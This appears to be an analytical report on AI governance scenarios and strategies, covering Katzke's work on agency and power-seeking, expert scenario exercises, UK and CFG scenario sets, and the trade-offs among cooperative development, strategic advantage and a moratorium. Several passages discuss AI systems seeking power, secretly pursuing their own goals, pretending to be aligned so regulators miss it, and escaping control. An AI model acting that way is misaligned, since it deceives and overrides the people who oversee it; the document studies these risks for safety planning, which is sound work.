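Katzke uses "agent" to mean a system that acts on something like beliefs, desires and intentions. A chess program is an agent in a minimal sense, but it has no beliefs about anything beyond the game, so it can't plan to take over the world. Eric Drexler has argued that superintelligence could consist entirely of limited systems, each providing a service such as translation. Katzke agrees that this is possible, but general agents might be easier to build for some valuable tasks, and a developer who hopes to gain a large advantage by being first might accept the extra risk.

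The usual reason to expect power-seeking is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will try to gain it. Katzke relies partly on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in giving several reasons for doubt:

- **Power doesn't help with every goal.** An agent that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources. Katzke adds that such a goal may be hard to specify. If the agent measures time by your watch, it might destroy the watch.
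- **The general tendency may be weak.** Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen goals would be biased towards choices that leave it more options later. This bias might be small, and keeping options open isn't the same as acquiring power.
- **An AI system's goals won't be random.** Developers and training data will influence them. This could make power-seeking less likely, but it could also make it more likely, because money and status help with many of the goals that people have.
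- **Intelligence doesn't guarantee rationality.** An AI system might be a "messy" collection of competing habits and impulses. It could outperform people at its usual tasks and still fail to take an opportunity to gain power elsewhere.

The last point is the strongest objection to inferring power-seeking from intelligence alone, but Katzke gives a reason it might not hold for long. Being more rational helps with most goals, so an agent that can examine and improve its own reasoning might keep making itself more rational. Past some threshold, a messy agent could become one that pursues power whenever power is useful. He leaves the question to empirical research.

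The first of the two questions has become easier to answer since 2024. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how AI systems have developed from passive chatbots into increasingly autonomous agents. This development makes a strategy of not building agents much harder to carry out. It doesn't refute Drexler, who expected AI services to include agents for specific tasks. The grid can't represent this intermediate case, although Katzke treats agency as a matter of degree.

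### Threshold 2030

Convergence Analysis and Metaculus tried scenarios out on a group of experts at Threshold 2030, a conference in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. The conference report by Convergence Analysis counts 30 participants, not 25 as some accounts have it. They considered the economic effects of three possible levels of AI in 2030:

1. AI systems are better versions of the language models of 2024, but they still depend on human direction.
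2. AI outperforms people at 95% of well-defined tasks, but it still needs oversight and is worse at combining tasks and communicating with people.
3. AI outperforms people at all cognitive work and can directly replace them in nearly all jobs.

On the first day, the participants wrote over 100 pages on what the economy and society would look like at each level. On the second, they split into five groups and drew diagrams of what would determine productivity, the spread of AI, inequality, the position of developing countries and quality of life. They also debated whether workers' share of national income would rise or fall, and proposed more than 80 questions for forecasters.

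In the writing exercises, participants described modest unemployment at the first level and rates of up to 40% at the third, with governments paying a universal basic income. Their forecasts for 2030 were much less dramatic, with 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians, a 2% increase in global unemployment and a stable share of income for workers.

Convergence Analysis concludes that the participants expected practical obstacles to slow the spread of AI even if its capabilities improved rapidly. Participants made that argument in the debates, but their forecasts are weak evidence for the conclusion, because they were based on the participants' own expectations about AI, not on any of the three scenarios. A forecaster who thought the third level was unlikely by 2030 would also have predicted small changes. The organisers would have had to ask for the same forecasts at each level to separate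 the two explanations.

Convergence intended the first level as a modest outcome for 2030, but AI passed it within two years. According to the Government Office for Science, AI systems were already operating with high autonomy in 2026. The longest software tasks they could complete with about a 50% success rate grew from roughly four minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

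### Scenario sets from 2025 and 2026

Members of the AI Scenarios Network, Convergence's network of researchers, criticised one another's scenarios. One participant, the Centre for Future Generations, prepared its own set between August 2024 and April 2025. Bullock and Qureshi were among the 20 experts who reviewed the drafts.

The Centre began with 25 parameters and kept nine that would affect major decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. For example, it dropped job losses because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. This gives 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations.

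The researchers then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were implausible together. They ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not see AI as important enough to national security without it. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, which they revised after expert feedback. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios: a plateau, dominance by a few large companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid takeoff. It includes alternative endings and places the scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated AI development is.

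The Centre for Future Generations discarded some combinations because they were implausible, but it left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more to policymakers. It did not consider those futures unlikely. This choice is reasonable for scenarios meant to prepare governments for trouble, but it means that the number of scenarios that end badly doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is.

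Because the stories go year by year, readers can check them against events. In the plateau scenario of Özcan and colleagues, a shortage of data and investment stops companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026, and progress levels off. Progress has in fact remained rapid, so planners would have to move the slowdown later or give the scenario less weight.

The Government Office for Science made its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations, and removed the implausible ones to leave 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the June 2026 set, it separated job losses from the adoption of AI, so there are now six uncertainties: capability, access to AI, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each has a five-point scale, which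 allows 15,625 combinations, and the authors used research and expert judgement to arrive at five scenarios:

- **Slow Burn:** progress slows, and AI causes less disruption than expected.
- **Open Frontier:** progress slows, but openly available models spread widely and criminals misuse them.
- **Augmented Growth:** progress continues, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy:** progress continues, and AI displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers.
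- **Take-Off:** AI surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some systems secretly pursue their own goals.

Neither organisation estimates how likely its scenarios are, so planners have to get probabilities from another source. The British scenarios also leave out the UK government's future policies, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes.

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its five scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used. It accepts that laws, costs or public distrust could keep adoption of very capable AI low, but none of the scenarios describes this. This is a serious gap because many participants at Threshold 2030 expected adoption to lag behind capability, and Barhoumi and colleagues use a similar future as their baseline. Officials who rely only on the British scenarios could prepare for mass job losses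 or for weak AI and still have no plan for powerful AI that most businesses have barely begun to use.

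## Testing strategies against the scenarios

Planners need a way to judge how well a strategy does in each scenario. Katzke's February 2024 review offers two criteria. A threat model describes an existential catastrophe and the path that leads to it, and a theory of victory describes a lasting state in which humanity has averted such a catastrophe, and how to get there.

### Threat models and theories of victory

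Researchers often sort threat models into four types: people misuse AI deliberately, competition pushes companies or states into dangerous choices, an organisation causes an accident, or an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. One test of a strategy is whether it makes these catastrophes less likely.

That can be hard to judge. Some of the listed dangers, such as a massive cyberattack, would not directly threaten humanity's future, and Katzke considers it an open question which ones would. Smaller disasters can also raise or lower existential risk. AI-generated misinformation could weaken society's response to other threats, while a bad accident could serve as a warning. And a strategy that minimises the risk from AI might deprive people of AI's help against pandemics or nuclear war.

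Katzke thinks theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. He suggests three conditions for a good one, which Convergence Analysis developed in a post of June 2024:

- It should be plausible. A plan for every AI company to stop work immediately and voluntarily is not.
- It should guide action. Hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier gives nobody anything to do.
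- It should be sustainable, which for Katzke ideally means that the yearly risk keeps falling.

The last condition follows from arithmetic. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance stays below 2% however long humanity lasts.

A commenter replied that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were low enough, for example if the average time to a catastrophe were many millions of years. Katzke agreed. The commenter also thought that almost all the difficulty was in reaching a low rate, but Katzke was less sure. He suggested that nuclear risk might have been acceptable after the fall of the Soviet Union if it had kept decreasing, which it did not.

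The June post accepts either a negligible constant risk or a falling one. But it gives several hundred or several thousand years as an example of an acceptable average time to failure, which is too lenient. At a constant rate, an average of 1,000 years still means about a 10% chance of catastrophe each century.

The post also requires that humanity keep the freedom to change course later, and that a theory of victory work across all plausible scenarios. A single plan is unlikely to work in all of them, so the team expects a robust theory of victory to be a set of conditional plans, one for each scenario or group of scenarios.

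### Moratorium, Leviathan or defence

The June post discusses three theories of victory without choosing between them. In a **moratorium**, countries agree to indefinitely prevent AI development beyond some threshold, and enforce this by controlling access to computing power. They could lift the ban later if they found reliable safeguards. The main difficulty is getting every capable country to comply when advanced AI promises military advantage and large economic benefits.

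A commenter argued that a permanent ban would require controls on personal computers as well as data centres, because more efficient algorithms may eventually allow a laptop to run a dangerous model. The commenter thought that controlling data centres might be enough for 10 or 20 years. If so, a moratorium is a good way to gain time for research but doubtful as a permanent solution.

An **AI Leviathan** is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that stops anyone else from developing TAI. Several countries might create it together, or the first to develop TAI might impose it on the rest. The second route resembles Bertrand Russell's 1945 suggestion that the United States could use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm. The main difficulty is that any mistake in the Leviathan's design could become permanent.

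Convergence Analysis suggests that a Leviathan is not worth building if the first TAI system is more likely to pursue harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. This compares the wrong probabilities. Suppose the system has a 40% chance of pursuing harmful goals and a moratorium has a 30% chance of success. Planners who followed this rule would reject the Leviathan, even though it has up to a 60% chance of working. If the two kinds of failure are equally bad, planners should compare the chance of harmful goals with the chance that the moratorium fails, which here is 70%.

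**Defensive acceleration**, a term from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, means developing protective technologies, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases, faster than dangerous ones. Companies have little commercial reason to put protective technologies first, so governments would have to pay for defensive research and perhaps ban some offensive technologies. Predicting which technologies will mainly help defenders is also hard. One commenter rejected the idea, arguing that a single uncontrolled model might help cause a devastating attack that many well-behaved models could not stop. The team thought defensive acceleration might work better alongside another theory, such as a moratorium.

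One reader proposed another possibility, in which a few powers have TAI and avoid conflict through cooperation or mutual deterrence. Another replied that this balance would not survive a race to build ever more capable systems. The team similarly objects to relying on nuclear deterrence, because it works only while governments behave rationally.

### Three strategies on one map

The team's fullest test of strategies against scenarios came in December 2024. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compare three courses of action that governments and AI companies could begin now:

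- **Cooperative Development:** governments use regulation and international agreements to give responsible developers a lead. Several developers build TAI, and society uses it to defend itself against dangerous AI. Buterin's proposal is one version.
- **Strategic Advantage:** the United States or a group of allies takes effective control of its AI companies and races to build aligned TAI first, then uses its dominance to prevent misuse by others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued for something similar.
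- **Global Moratorium:** countries slow or halt the most advanced AI development until they have better safeguards. *A Narrow Path*, a report that Martin and colleagues cite, proposes a pause of 20 years.

These strategies roughly match the theories of victory called defensive acceleration, the AI Leviathan and the moratorium. But a theory of victory describes a permanent solution, and success with one of these strategies might only make the world safer for a time.

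The map's two axes are the time until TAI and the difficulty of alignment. TAI here means AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, a stricter definition than Bullock and McKernon's. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make powerful AI reliably pursue what its developers intend, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1–3, current training methods are enough. At levels 4–7, developers also need experimental techniques, such as tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. At levels 8–10, they need fundamentally new approaches, or the problem has no solution.

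Martin and colleagues present their preferences as a heat map, which the following table simplifies:

| Alignment | TAI in under 5 years | TAI in 5–20 years | TAI in over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if TAI is extremely close | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with closer oversight, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
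| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

Cooperative Development needs time because defences work only after much of society has adopted them, while a single attacker can use a new weapon as soon as it exists. It also works better when alignment is easy, since many developers can then build defensive systems that people can trust. If alignment is moderately difficult, an AI system might pretend to be aligned, and ordinary regulation may not detect the pretence.

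Strategic Advantage is more attractive when TAI is close, because there is less time to negotiate and a greater danger that malicious groups will obtain powerful systems. A central project could also put as much effort into alignment as its leaders wanted, although the pressure to win might lead them to skimp on it. If TAI is far away, starting a race only speeds up AI development and worsens international rivalry.

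If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who builds TAI first, because any TAI would turn against its makers. Martin and colleagues call this a "suicide race" and favour a moratorium unless TAI is decades away. If it is decades away, they prefer to keep cooperating, since researchers might find safer kinds of AI and it may be too early to put political effort into a ban. This reasoning works if alignment needs new ideas, but not if it is impossible, because waiting would then only postpone the need for a moratorium.

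Some forecasters now give shorter timelines, which would put planners in the first column. Cooperative Development is missing from that column, so planners would have to choose between the strategy that Martin and colleagues consider riskiest and the one they consider hardest to achieve.

The map represents its authors' judgement, not the output of a model, and it depends on several assumptions:

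- All three strategies are feasible in principle. Martin and colleagues still think Cooperative Development would be the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest.
- Planners find the three about equally attractive before they consider timelines and alignment. Martin and colleagues call this unrealistic.
- Good-faith talks with China and other major AI powers are possible, and strong evidence of danger could lead countries to slow down together.
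- Regulators can require meaningful safety tests, and companies may honestly try to comply.
- Malicious groups will not always overtake government-backed projects to build aligned TAI.

Because of the second assumption, the map shows only how timelines and alignment difficulty should shift a planner's preference. Someone who expects Strategic Advantage to cause a world war should object to it somewhat less when alignment is easy and TAI is near, but may still reject it.

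Planners who are unsure which scenario they face also need to know whether they can change strategy later. Cooperative Development can turn into a moratorium through steadily stricter rules, or into Strategic Advantage if governments take over the leading companies. Leaving Strategic Advantage is much harder, because arms races are difficult to stop and the race will have damaged trust between countries. A moratorium can lead back to Cooperative Development, as *A Narrow Path* intends. But if chips keep improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly once the pause ends. A switch from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage seems infeasible.

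Martin and colleagues therefore suggest Cooperative Development as the default when circumstances allow. But its flexibility helps less on short timelines, because governments may have no time to negotiate a moratorium after learning they need one.

### Choosing without knowing the scenario

A commenter objected that Cooperative Development and Strategic Advantage make sense only if planners are extremely confident that alignment is easy. The commenter argued that misaligned AI would be so much worse than a delay that planners should favour a moratorium if there is even a modest chance that alignment is hard, unless the moratorium would probably prevent beneficial AI forever.

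One author replied that the map shows the best strategy for planners who already know the scenario. The author agreed that a full calculation, with probabilities for each timeline and level of difficulty, would probably favour a moratorium more than the map does. But governments might adopt a moratorium and then fail to enforce it. Careful developers would then lose their lead, and a reckless one could build dangerous AI before anyone had defences against it. The author considered this half-successful moratorium the worst outcome if alignment is feasible.

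Suppose that proceeding with TAI loses 100 units of value if alignment is hard and none if it is easy, while a successful moratorium loses 20 units either way. If *p* is the probability that alignment is hard, proceeding has an expected loss of 100*p*, so the moratorium is better when *p* is above 20%.

Suppose that half of all moratoriums fail. A failed moratorium loses 100 if alignment is hard, and the delay loses 20 if alignment is easy. The expected loss is then 60*p* + 20(1 − *p*), and the moratorium is better only when *p* is above a third. In the last row of the table, a failed moratorium also lets a reckless developer take the lead, which raises the loss in the easy case from 20 to 50.

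| Choice | Expected loss if alignment is hard | Expected loss if alignment is easy | Moratorium is better if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | – |
| Moratorium that always succeeds | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Moratorium that fails half the time | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| The same, with a reckless developer taking the lead | 60 | 35 | 47% |

The break-even point rises above 20% only because a failed moratorium would leave the world worse off than no moratorium at all. Planners therefore need to know both how likely a moratorium is to fail and how much damage a failure would do.

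A successful moratorium might also cost more than 20. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that governments would tend to extend a temporary pause because they would have no way to prove that a new system was safe. If the cost rose to 50, even a moratorium certain to succeed would be worthwhile only if the chance of hard alignment were at least 50%.

The commenter's basic point holds for every case in the table, because a planner who thinks alignment is probably easy can still do best by supporting a moratorium. It fails if a successful moratorium costs 50 or more.

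### The case against racing

The same commenter thought the analysis gave too little weight to the arms race that Strategic Advantage would accelerate. The author replied that the strategy's main purpose was to stop TAI from spreading to malicious groups, and that planners should choose it only if they had good evidence that a race was unavoidable.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing more directly. Supporters of racing assume that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and finds that they would make a race extremely dangerous.

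The first danger is war. If American ASI could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. China might not attack if it didn't realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but something that large would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, which would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety.

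If the project escaped attack, its developers might still lose control of the system. ASI would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, and that speed would leave little time to develop new ways to control it. Even a controlled system could threaten democracy, because the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country.

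Katzke and Futerman see racing as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Many supporters of racing regard it as unavoidable, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect inspections could keep both sides out of a race.

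That conclusion depends on the payoffs. A government that expected to win quickly, without a war or loss of control, might value victory at more than 10 points, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation therefore requires leaders to believe these dangers are real, and Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than verification.

Their argument is a strong reason to doubt the choice of Strategic Advantage in the upper left of the map, which Martin and colleagues favour because alignment there is easy and TAI is near. Easy alignment removes much of the danger of losing control, but the risks of war and concentrated power remain. The argument applies less to preventing the spread of dangerous AI, which can be a reason to centralise development even if no country gains a decisive military advantage.

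### Two proposals from late 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal is closest to Cooperative Development, with a possible moratorium at each limit. Martin and colleagues also discuss moratoriums that begin when AI reaches a certain capability, but theirs would bind countries. An agreement among companies would do little to restrain a developer that refused to join.

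The limits would also need a good measure of capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, is much closer to a moratorium. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law.

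The map does not cover a pause in one country, because Martin and colleagues assume a global moratorium. If alignment is easy, the United States could lose its lead to less careful developers by pausing. If alignment is very hard, the pause would delay catastrophe only until another country built TAI, unless the United States used that time to persuade others to pause too. The bill therefore makes most sense as a first step towards an international agreement.

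Enforcing such an agreement may also be harder than it looked in 2024. Katzke and Futerman expected an ASI project to need enormous data centres that other countries could easily observe, but warned that more efficient algorithms could change this. Kaplan writes that most of the recent growth in AI capabilities has come from better algorithms, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A treaty that limited only the size of training runs would have to keep lowering its limit as algorithms improved.
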